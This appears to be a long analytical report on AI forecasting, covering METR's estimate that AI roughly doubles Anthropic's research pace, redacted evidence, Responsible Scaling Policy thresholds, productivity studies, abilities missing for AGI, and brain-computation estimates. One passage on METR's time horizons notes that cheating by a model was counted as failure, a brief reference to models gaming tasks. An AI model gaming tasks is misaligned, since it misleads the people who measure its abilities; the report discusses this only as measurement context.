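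Evidence from OpenAI gives this explanation some support. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI reported in November that its rate of progress on a measure similar to METR's had risen only slightly, although many of its employees were using tens of thousands of dollars' worth of AI resources a day. If heavy use of agents were enough to double a company's rate of progress, OpenAI should have sped up more. But its baseline may already include the acceleration of 2024, and the two companies' models may not be equally helpful to researchers.

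Naam reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Their analysis does not establish how much came from AI. This need not contradict METR, since a company can spend more on staff, experiments or data without enlarging its training runs faster. The two explanations also overlap, because when Anthropic pays for more agent work, an economist may count the bill as an input while METR counts the result as a contribution from AI.

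If reasoning training caused the change, Anthropic's scores should keep rising at the new, steady rate. If AI assistance caused it, the rate should keep increasing as the assistants improve. One year of scores from a handful of models is too little to tell which prediction is right.

### What Anthropic held back

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report of about 100 pages, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that details of what drives the research speed-up are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and added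 that it's "hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up the research.

METR was free to state its overall conclusions. It takes no payment from AI companies, though Anthropic let it use its models for free for this work. During the project, one METR researcher received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the researcher's work, and METR's rules would now require someone in that position to withdraw. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticizes a company's redactions. Outsiders have to treat much of the estimate as expert testimony, though none of these facts is a reason to think it dishonest.

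The redacted evidence may also be less decisive than its redaction suggests. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it, though thezvi takes METR to be implying that there is a stronger case than the public one. METR saw no sign that limits on algorithms, compute or data would stop progress over the following 12 months, but it has little confidence in that finding because its view of these bottlenecks had changed several times as more details arrived.

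### Whether AI has doubled the pace

Anthropic's earlier public statements were more cautious than METR's. Its public risk report of August 2026 acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, but put it below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which the company thought more likely too high than too low, though it also called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from numbers in that version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. In September the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, according to thezvi. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR thinks the public August report "overall understates" the acceleration.

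This small difference matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and when it is plausible that the cause is AI automating research rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs. Anthropic said in the prospectus for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the unredacted report, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR finds it plausible that the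 models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

Cotra's reading fits the wording, which requires overall progress to double and AI to be a plausible cause. AI needn't supply the whole factor of two, so a contribution of 1.7 could be enough. The baseline is a weaker point in her case. METR compared recent progress with an average from March 2024 to October 2025, and it admits that Anthropic's early growth may have been unusually slow. If so, doubling that pace is easier than doubling the fastest sustained pace.

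### Staff estimates, code counts and a controlled trial

Anthropic's employees report far larger gains than its benchmark scores show. In informal polls, employees who used its most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. Staff using Claude Mythos 5 had reported half that gain a few months earlier. METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into their answers, and partly because one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

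A twelvefold gain is a very strong claim, because it requires researchers to eliminate eleven-twelfths of the hours they used to spend on the same work, including time in meetings and time thinking about what to try next. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* applies a similar test to an earlier claim of a fourfold gain. Taken literally, that claim means Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI if its technical staff instead worked four times as fast at every part of the job, which the essay considers very unlikely. Staff opinion is poor evidence either for gains this large or for the conclusion that models cannot yet automate research. In May, METR (2026) criticized a staff survey that Anthropic had used to support the second conclusion, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer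 as a "no".

People can badly misjudge their own speed, as METR found in a 2025 randomized trial. In the trial, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 real tasks from projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. They took 19% longer with AI. They had expected it to save them 24% of the time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. They therefore overestimated AI's effect on their speed by a factor of 1.19/0.8, or about 1.5. An error of that size would reduce a reported 12-fold gain to 8-fold, so it can't by itself reconcile the polls with a doubling of progress.

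The slowdown in that trial applies to the tools of early 2025, and no comparable trial covers those of late 2026. When METR tried to repeat the experiment, developers had come to rely on AI so much that they would not work without it, according to *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026). Even if some had agreed to, the result would be biased, because the people and tasks that benefit most from AI would be missing. Developers had also changed how they work with AI, so time spent on a task no longer measured their effort well. METR believes the productivity gain has grown, but says this design can no longer measure it reliably. Bowley adds that even a sound trial of this kind would cover individual contributors to open-source projects, not teams in large organisations.

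Counts of code don't rely on people's assessments of themselves, but they need a different kind of interpretation. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day as they had between 2021 and 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own view, argues that the increase still implies a large productivity gain. In all his models, coding agents alone make researchers more than twice as productive, assuming each line of code is as good and as concise as before.

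A simple calculation shows what such an inference depends on. In one standard economic model, output is proportional to

C^a × N^(1−a)

where C is the amount of code, N is the amount of all other work, and *a* is coding's share of the job. With eight times the code and no change in the rest, output rises by a factor of 8^a. That is 2.8 if coding was half the job, 2 if it was a third, and 1.7 if it was a quarter. If half the extra code is padding, the true factor for code is 4.5, and the last figure falls to about 1.5. Kwa says that colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion, and that only Claude has checked his mathematics.

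### Naam's comparison with OpenAI and Google

A rise in the index or the code counts doesn't show what an agent can finish on its own. More direct evidence comes from OpenAI, which in September 2026 published its agents' success rates on research tasks of different lengths for each month from January to July. Google released a similar chart for a single period with its Gemini 4 Argon model, and OpenAI extended its series in November with a revised method. Naam calculates from these data that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

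He compares these with the 80% horizons expected from METR's scale, which are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Those ratios imply expected horizons of about 8.8 hours and 6.2 hours. He puts the overestimate in the original AI 2027 scenario, which the AI Futures Project published in 2025, at more than a hundredfold, though he credits the group with warning that real work could differ greatly from METR's tasks.

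Naam attributes the gap mainly to benchmarks favouring clean tasks that a program can mark. Hanania, in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, uses Naam's chart against a critic who had cited METR's horizons, the Epoch index and RE-Bench as reasons to expect AGI soon. Hanania adds no new data, so the argument still depends on Naam's comparison, and several features of that comparison make the gap look wider than it is.

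The 8.8 and 6.2 hours are estimates converted from index scores by the rule that five points double the horizon; METR did not measure them. METR did measure an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview, about 12 times the OpenAI figure and 21 times Google's. These smaller ratios may understate the gap, because newer models probably have longer horizons than Mythos, but part of Naam's larger ratios comes from projecting beyond what METR tested.

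METR also timed people who were new to the code and may have needed up to ten times as long as someone familiar with it. If OpenAI's task lengths reflect how long its own researchers would take, a factor of up to 10 in each gap comes from this difference in timing rather than the models' ability. Dividing the gaps by 10 leaves factors of 3.3 and 4.1. Ten is the top of the estimated range, so the remaining gaps could well be larger.

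The choice of an 80% success rate also matters. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of its two-to-four-hour tasks in October 2026, which implies a 50% horizon of roughly two and a half hours. METR's 50% horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, with cheating counted as failure, was about 11 hours, or four times as long. The working week reported for GPT-6 Astra and other recent models on METR's revised suite is 16 times as long as the horizon for OpenAI's agents. Differences in familiarity with the code could explain all of the first gap and most of the second.

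The gap is so much wider at 80% partly because some requests fail whatever their length. A researcher may ask for something ambiguous or impossible, or the tools may break. Suppose this ruins 10% of requests, and success on the others follows the curve METR fitted to Mythos. To succeed on 80% of all requests, the agent must then succeed on 89% of the others. Its 80% horizon falls by more than half, while its 50% horizon falls by less than a quarter. Naam has already raised OpenAI's figure to allow for such failures, so adjusting for them again would count them twice. But his 16-minute figure depends heavily on how many failures he attributes to the request rather than the model. He doesn't describe Google's nine-minute figure as adjusted.

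The choice of tasks could bias the success rate in either direction. Researchers give an agent tasks they think it can do, which raises the rate, but they may keep trying harder ones as their trust grows, which lowers it. If a researcher corrects an agent halfway through and the company records a success, the data overstate what the agent can do alone. METR's tasks exclude such help, so in this respect the company figures may overstate the models' abilities more than the benchmark does.

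### Whether the gap is growing

Naam's claim about growth would matter more to a forecast than the size of the gap on any one date. If the gap stays at a constant factor, it delays the forecast by a fixed time. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months if the horizon doubles every four months, and a factor of 10 is about 13 months. If performance on real work improves more slowly than performance on benchmarks, the delay keeps getting longer. Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than projected.

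OpenAI's longer tasks suggest faster growth. Its agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October, from about 23% to 46%. In odds, that is a rise from 0.30 to 0.85, a factor of 2.85. With the slope of METR's curve for Mythos, the horizon must have grown by

2.85^(1/0.845) = 3.5

in seven months. That is one doubling every 3.9 months, close to the pace on METR's own tasks.

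The two findings cover different periods and different levels of reliability, so both may be correct. Agents could have become much better at occasionally completing long tasks while still failing too many short ones. Those failures would be a serious problem for an employer who can't easily check the work, but a smaller one for a laboratory that can run many attempts and test the results. Five months is also a short time over which to infer a lasting difference in growth, especially when staff may be changing what they delegate.

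Naam is right that a 16-hour horizon on METR's scale does not mean 16 hours of a company researcher's work. OpenAI's data are good evidence that the horizon for such work is several times shorter, and perhaps well over ten times shorter. The data do not show that the models are 33 times less able than METR found, or settle whether the gap between the two horizons will keep widening.

### What the measurements say about distance from AGI

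METR's study of Anthropic measures the speed of progress, which isn't enough to predict when AGI will arrive. A sustained doubling of the pace would halve the time to some version of AGI, but that could mean five years instead of ten, or thirty instead of sixty. The study also measures progress on well-specified tasks, and abilities that are harder to test may be improving more slowly.

Success rates inside the companies measure how far agents have come only in AI research, which suits them unusually well. They can't show that a system is AGI as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it, because that definition covers every mainly non-physical occupation. They are relevant to the AI Futures Project's Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). A company would not yet choose agents that fail more than half of the tasks that take two to four hours over the world's best researchers. But one month's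 failure rate can't show how long agents will take to reach that level.

Productivity trials measure a person and a tool together. A tool that does nine-tenths of every task, but always needs someone to do the last tenth, could make staff ten times as productive without being able to do any of their jobs. So even if a twelvefold gain were real, AGI could still be some way off.

The evidence closest to the definition of SAR concerns work that AI does without a person. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting them. Bot Mutiny reports METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training. However, researchers described "signs of life" that suggested such contributions could come soon.

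## Asking which abilities are still missing

When an AI agent fails at research, some people expect the failure to disappear as developers train larger models for longer. Others think the agent lacks an ability that general intelligence requires, and that extending present methods won't supply it. If the second group is right, forecasts that extend the trend in test scores will give too early a date for general AI.

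The argument from missing abilities depends on three claims: present systems lack the ability, the forecast event requires it, and no extension of present methods will supply it in time. People can accept one without the others. In an April 2026 interview, Hassabis named continual learning, memory and consistency among the problems researchers must solve before AGI, according to *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* in Tom's Guide. He has since shortened his estimate for AGI to two or three years, so he evidently expects researchers to solve them soon.

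### How many researchers expect to need a breakthrough

Sceptics often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in which 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 475 people took part, 67% of them academics and 53% from North America. The survey accompanied a panel of 24 experienced researchers who worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025, so the answers predate GPT-5 and later systems.

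The 76% may also come from far fewer than 475 answers, because respondents chose which topics to answer. AAAI (2025) reports that 31% of respondents, or about 147 people, answered the questions on robots and other embodied AI. If a similar number answered the question on AGI, the 76% would be about 112 people.

The phrase "current approaches" is also vague. Training models to reason was still new at the time, so a respondent could have counted it as a current approach or as a new idea. More than 60% of respondents also said that a system approaching human reasoning would have to be at least half symbolic, meaning it works with explicit rules and statements, as a proof checker does. Today's agents are neural networks that write and run ordinary programs, so it is hard to say whether they count as half symbolic.

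The October 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 researchers is newer but much smaller. Playtech reports that 52.4% thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% thought current methods were enough, and 26.2% thought they might be. The two surveys had different respondents and questions, so the difference between 76% and 52.4% doesn't show that researchers changed their minds. Even a random sample of 103 would have a margin of error of about ten points.

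The same poll shows that people can think AGI needs a breakthrough and still expect it soon. About 68 of the 103 respondents said that AGI already exists or will arrive within five years, and 54 said that it needs a breakthrough, so at least 19 must have said both. A few of them may have contradicted themselves by saying that AGI already exists and still needs a breakthrough, but the others must expect the breakthrough within five years.

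### Scoring ten abilities separately

Identifying missing abilities requires a list of what general intelligence includes. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) bases its list on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. Psychologists developed that theory by giving people many different tests and using a statistical method called factor analysis to find which scores rise and fall together. They used the resulting groups to define the theory's broad abilities. The paper defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It gives a system up to 10 points for each of ten abilities, and a system with 100 points is AGI. The list leaves out movement and touch.

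| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find a warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated rule | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Extend a list of numbers, then reverse it | 2 | 4 |
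| Long-term memory storage | Recall a grocery list from an earlier conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk; repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out a passage within a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The separate scores are more useful than the total. GPT-5 lacked 43 points, 22 of them in the three kinds of memory. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with no long-term memory storage could score 90 and still be severely impaired, like a person with amnesia. The total hides this because it is a sum, so strength in one ability can offset weakness in another. If we multiplied the ten scores and took the tenth root, GPT-5 would get zero.

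These scores are now out of date. A claim in late 2026 that AI is "57% of the way to AGI" describes GPT-5, which was released in August 2025. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still relied on the original figures. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticizes the plain average and applies a different average to newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. But it uses 17 benchmarks in place of the ten abilities, so its results don't extend the original series of scores.

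*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the framework with fixing the ten areas in advance, which prevents a developer from passing a system on the strength of its best subjects. However, the framework measures how many areas a system covers but doesn't require the system to apply its skills in new conditions. It also has no rule on whether a system passes if it performs only when prompted.

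### Learning from experience after training

Continual learning means that experience during use has a lasting effect on what a system can do, much as a person gets better at a new job over the first months. A language model's weights stay fixed once training ends, so whatever it picks up during a task is lost when the task ends unless software saves it and supplies it again. Hendrycks and colleagues test continual learning with requests such as formatting a balance sheet to a standard the user discussed earlier in the week, and neither GPT-4 nor GPT-5 earned a point.

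More recent evidence comes mainly from people who build the systems. Hassabis's list dates from April 2026. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* reports that in May, Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead Google's Gemini models, said today's models would probably have seemed like AGI to him seven years earlier. But he said they still can't learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs. Both men have a commercial reason to play down weaknesses in Google's products, which makes their admissions more credible.

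The usual workarounds are to give the model a very long context, so that it can reread everything relevant, or to let it search a store of notes and documents. Hendrycks and colleagues object that long contexts take a lot of computing power, can overload the model's attention, and don't scale to work that needs days or weeks of accumulated context. They add that search retrieves facts but doesn't replace a memory that experience keeps updating. Their claim about scale looks weaker than it did in 2025, because METR's revised tests suggest that recent models can finish tasks that take a person a working week. But those tasks start from a written brief and don't require a model to remember earlier work, such as what a client disliked last spring.

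Wiblin's comparison of newcomers with people who already know the code suggests that learning a code base on the job can sometimes multiply output by ten. A model starts each job without this knowledge. It can make up some of the difference by reading the whole code base in minutes, but much of what an employee knows was never written down.

In *Do we already have AGI?*, Benjamin Todd considers a related defence, that the raw intelligence for AGI already exists and only needs suitable software around it. He replies that some of the gaps look like gaps in skill, and that if software is the missing part, AGI doesn't exist until somebody builds that software. His reply is right about the present, but it leaves open how long building the software will take. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest one possible design, a small set of extra weights that the system keeps adjusting as it works. Engineers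 have used such add-ons to adapt finished models since 2021, but updating them continually without damaging older skills or storing mistakes remains unsolved.

So continual learning may need years of research or only good engineering, and a forecast should allow for both. The blogger Scott Alexander does this in *My AI Opinions*, giving a 25% chance that AI will be intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. One of his reasons for the later dates is that memory could hold AI back in a way that "hackish scratchpads can't compensate for".

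### Learning from few examples

A system can have thousands of skills and still be slow to acquire the next one. Yann LeCun, who now works at AMI Labs on alternatives to today's language models, considers this the decisive weakness. In May 2026 he said that current models aren't intelligent, because intelligence shows in solving new problems without prior training, not in accumulated knowledge or skill. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, has long held a similar view. In October, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) repeated his complaint that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years, but he made that complaint in 2024 and wasn't judging the models of 2026.

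Those models have weakened the case. GPT-5 earned only two of the four points for induction, which means finding the rule behind a set of examples, and none for adaptation, which means inferring a rule from being told "right" or "wrong". Since then, scores on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 have risen from almost nothing to well over half, which a model that could only repeat practised skills would not have managed.

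LeCun can still answer that the developers may have trained their models on very many similar games. A person learns a new game in minutes without such preparation. To settle the point, researchers would have to compare how much relevant practice the models and the people had before the test, but developers don't publish enough about their training to allow this.

Whether a forecast depends on AI learning from few examples, as people do, varies with the tasks it covers. If a company can train a model on a million examples of a task before selling it, customers needn't care that a person would have needed only ten. But they will care when a million examples don't exist, as with tasks involving the habits of one office or a disease that appeared last month. A definition of AGI that covers almost every non-physical occupation includes many such tasks.

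### Reliability over long work

Long tasks punish small error rates. Suppose an agent makes an error that it doesn't catch on a fraction ε of its steps, and that any such error ruins the task. Its chance of finishing *n* steps is

(1 − ε)^*n*

With an error rate of 1% per step, the agent completes a 100-step task 37% of the time. If it learns to catch and correct nine errors out of ten, the rate of uncaught errors, ε, falls to 0.1% and the agent completes the task 90% of the time. The length of task it completes half the time is about 0.69/ε steps, so halving ε doubles that length. On this view, METR's horizon has doubled repeatedly because developers have kept reducing uncaught errors, and it will keep doubling for as long as they can do so, without any special breakthrough in reliability.

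But the calculation doesn't fit METR's data very well. If errors occurred at a constant rate, the 50% horizon would be about 3.1 times the 80% horizon. For Claude Mythos Preview, it was at least 5.2 times as long. The model failed more short tasks than random slips would explain, probably because it lacked the skills to do some of them at all. Better checking won't fix those failures. Developers may be able to train the missing skills, but only after finding out what they are.

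False statements are another kind of unreliability. To test for them, Hendrycks and colleagues ask about Napoleon's strategy in his South African campaign and check whether the model says there was no such campaign. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both earned none of the four points for avoiding made-up claims. Developers reduce the problem by letting models look up facts, which works when the fact is in a document.

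Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Gary Marcus draw opposite conclusions from this unevenness. In R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, Brockman estimates that AI is 70 to 80% of the way to AGI. That figure isn't based on a test, so nobody can check it. He expects AGI within a couple of years and says it will still be "jagged", though good enough for almost any intellectual task on a computer. The article traces this idea to Andrej Karpathy, another OpenAI co-founder, who observed that the best models solve complex mathematics but struggle with "some very dumb problems".

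Marcus anticipated this argument in a talk from October 2025 that appeared online in March 2026. He said people have been promising for 25 years to fix such errors next year with a little more data. He also argued that the link between scale and ability is only an observed regularity, and that it has begun to fade. He is right that nothing guarantees the trend, but the Epoch Capabilities Index rose about as fast in the year after his talk as in the year before. Much of that rise may have come from new training methods rather than scale alone, so it is stronger evidence against a general slowdown than against his doubts about scale.

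### Choosing research questions

A good researcher picks important questions that she has some chance of answering. This skill is hard to train by reinforcement learning, because the reward may take years to arrive and experts disagree about it when it does. The ten-ability framework barely covers this skill. Its closest task is to produce many ideas quickly, which is different from recognizing which idea deserves a year of work.

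The results in mathematics show the gap between solving a problem and choosing one. The Riemann hypothesis was already famous when Claude worked on it. In Brockman's favourite example, a physicist who had worked on a problem for some time gave it to an OpenAI model and had a solution 12 hours later. In both cases, people had already decided what was worth solving. When METR had models design AI evaluations, a task that consists mostly of choosing the question, its staff found none of the results useful.

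Developers have two plausible ways around the lack of judgement. They could train models on the record of which past projects succeeded, though some of those projects succeeded because they were fashionable rather than right. Or they could test many more ideas, since an organisation that can try a thousand mediocre ideas in a week may do better than one that spends the week choosing the best three. This second approach requires inexpensive experiments whose results a program can check, which are available in part of AI research but rarely in medicine or history. The lack of judgement should therefore delay AGI as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it more than it delays an AI that takes over much of the work of an AI company.

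### Understanding and acting in the physical world

To act in the physical world, a system must perceive its surroundings, predict how its movements will change them, and correct itself as it goes. AAAI's panel on embodied AI doubts that text or video can teach this. Writers leave out the common sense they assume everyone shares, and watching a video doesn't teach a system how to act. A robot can test cause and effect by pushing something and seeing what happens. Among those who chose the topic in AAAI's survey, 72% called robotics useful or essential for this research, though only 20% called it essential.

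GPT-5's scores fit the panel's view. The model earned two of the four points for interpreting pictures and video, but none for visual reasoning, which includes choosing the path a zipper should follow to close a suitcase. LeCun has argued that language models can't learn as a child does, and that such learning must come before true intelligence.

The panel is more optimistic about the problem than its criticism suggests. It admits that nobody can yet build a robot with human-level performance across a broad range of tasks, but it thinks researchers may have some or even most of the components, and it sees no intrinsic obstacle. It also says a body isn't strictly necessary for learning about causes. Engineers already train robots by reinforcement learning over very large numbers of simulated trials, and use language models to plan the robots' movements. It is still unclear whether simulations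 are realistic enough for the skills to work in a real kitchen.

This matters little for forecasts of AGI as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it, or of TED-AI, because both leave out physical work. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) includes it, so a forecaster who thinks robots that can do such work are decades away should give HLMI a much later date than the other two.

### Turning "it lacks X" into a claim that can fail

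No test result could disprove the claim that "language models don't really understand". To be useful in a forecast, a claim like this has to specify a test, a threshold, a date and what help the system may have. Someone also has to run the test. In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues judged a score of 100 "unlikely in the next year", which specified a test, a threshold and a date. The year has passed, but nobody can check the forecast properly because scores for the newest models haven't been published.

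Claims that AGI has arrived need the same treatment. When Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, announced "AGI has arrived" in September 2026, Marcus objected that Huang had given no evidence and no definition. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. Marcus helped write the ten-ability definition but now points to the ten requirements in a bet he made, several of which Forrester considers closer to superintelligence. A bet is a good way to make oneself accountable, but if its terms demand more than AGI, winning it won't show that AGI is absent.

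One claim that turned out to be wrong is that language models can't cope with anything unfamiliar. In the spring of 2026, a sceptic could have expressed it as a prediction that no language model would score 50% on ARC-AGI-3, with the Standard harness, before 2027. The best score in March was 0.50%, so the prediction looked safe. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gave further grounds for it. ARC Prize wrote out a strategy for each public game, then had coding agents compare it with the two models' recorded reasoning to find where they went wrong. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, which disproved the prediction almost four months before its deadline.

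Naming the harness in advance would have prevented an argument over whether Astra's 99.9% with OpenAI's own features should count. The threshold mattered even more, because a sceptic who had predicted that no model would solve every game, as people can, would still have been right on the Standard harness that day. So the result refutes the claim that such models can't handle new problems, but not the claim that people handle them better.

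The claim about long-term memory has lasted longer. In 2023 GPT-4 scored zero for both on-the-spot reasoning and memory storage, and a forecaster could not have told from those scores which gap would close first. A sceptic who predicted that OpenAI's next numbered model would still score zero for memory storage would have been right. GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4 and scored zero again, while its reasoning score rose to seven. Hassabis and Vinyals were still describing the gap in spring 2026, but nobody has published a storage score for a later model, so the claim has been tested only up to GPT-5.

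For a forecast of AGI, it would be better to test an agent's results than how its memory works. One such forecast could be that, by the end of 2027, no agent that does the same office job for three months, with daily corrections from a manager, will improve at least half as much as a new hire does. The agent could use notes, search or updates to its weights. If it succeeded by keeping very good notes, LeCun could still say that it doesn't learn as people do, but employers would have one less reason to prefer a person.

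## Estimating whether present hardware is enough

Present systems may lack an ability because nobody has found the right software, or because computers are still too weak to run it. The human brain offers some evidence about the second explanation, since it does everything AGI would have to do on about 20 watts. If computers already do more arithmetic than a brain seems to need, weak chips are probably not holding AI back.

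### How Carlsmith estimated the brain's computation

A common starting point is Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts. He measured computing power in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division.

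Joe Carlsmith asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any cognitive task that a brain can do. His summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge before building a new one. That many bricks would be enough, but a better design might need fewer. Copying a particular brain in detail is a different job and could take far more computing power.

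Carlsmith relies most on counting signals. Neurons, the brain's signalling cells, send brief electrical pulses to one another across junctions called synapses. The brain has about 10^11 neurons and between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, and he thinks an average neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second. The synapses therefore handle between

10^14 × 0.1 = 10^13 and 10^15 × 1 = 10^15

signals a second. A simple model of a signal's effect on the next neuron takes about one FLOP. Carlsmith allows up to 100 in case the effect is more complicated, which gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He gets the same range by allowing each neuron 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s to "decide" whether to fire. He thinks learning probably fits within it too, but is less sure. The brain also has slower or less precise signals, such as chemicals that spread between cells, and he expects these to add little to the total even if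 they matter to how the brain works. He sets aside proposals that the brain computes by quantum effects.

Another method estimates the computation done by the retina, the layer at the back of the eye that does the first stage of visual processing, and scales it up to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer could detect edges and motion as the retina does with 10^9 calculations a second. The brain exceeds the retina by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or energy use. But the retina does more than Moravec assumed, such as anticipating motion, and neural networks that predict its output need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s.

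Carlsmith made a similar calculation for the visual cortex, using a program that classifies an image with 10^9 FLOP. He had to guess how much of the brain does comparable work and how far the program falls short of a person, and he calls these guesses "very made-up".

The brain's energy use puts a rough upper limit on its computation. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least about 3 × 10^−21 joules, so the brain's 20 watts can power at most about 7 × 10^21 erasures a second. If each FLOP erases one bit, an ideal computer using the same power could do at most about 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. This limit might not apply to the brain, since the brain need not compute with operations that erase bits, but several experts told Carlsmith they were confident that it needs far fewer FLOP/s.

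The last method compares how fast brains and computers move information. AI Impacts estimated the rate at which signals cross synapses in the brain. It found that eight leading supercomputers had 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each comparable step per second, and multiplied the brain's rate by that ratio to get a figure in FLOP/s. The AI researcher Paul Christiano made a looser comparison with an older Nvidia chip and got a lower figure. Carlsmith did not check either estimate.

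| Method | Estimate for the whole brain (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|
| Counting signals at synapses | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Scaling up from the retina, Moravec's figure | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Scaling up from the retina, neural networks | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Scaling up from the visual cortex | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Energy limit | At most about 7 × 10^21 |
| Communication, AI Impacts | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Communication, Christiano | 10^14 or less |

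Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to perform the brain's tasks, and gives less than a 10% chance that they require more than 10^21. The agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because AI Impacts' estimate also depends on how often neurons fire. Carlsmith also warns that his choice of experts may have favoured low figures.

### One chip, one data centre and thirty years

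Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, is still the standard unit for comparing data centres. *Largest AI Data Center* (Cottier, 2026) gives its peak speed as 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. That is about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s, twice Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. Real programs rarely reach a chip's peak speed, so by that estimate one H100 does roughly as much arithmetic as one brain.

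The data centre with the most computing power is Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts it at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, or about 3 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

To compare learning as well as running, we can multiply the brain's rate by the length of a childhood and early career. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so at 10^15 FLOP/s a brain does

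10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 FLOP

by the age of 30. The largest training run with a public estimate is that of Grok 4, a 2025 model from Musk's company, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI. Developers may have spent more on later models without publishing the figures. The table repeats the comparison for other estimates of the brain.

| Brain's rate (FLOP/s) | Brains matched by Colossus 2 | FLOP in 30 years | Grok 4's training compared with 30 years |
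|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 300 million | 10^22 | 50,000 times as much |
| 10^15 | 3 million | 10^24 | 500 times as much |
| 10^17 | 30,000 | 10^26 | 5 times as much |
| 10^21 | 3 | 10^30 | 1/2,000 as much |

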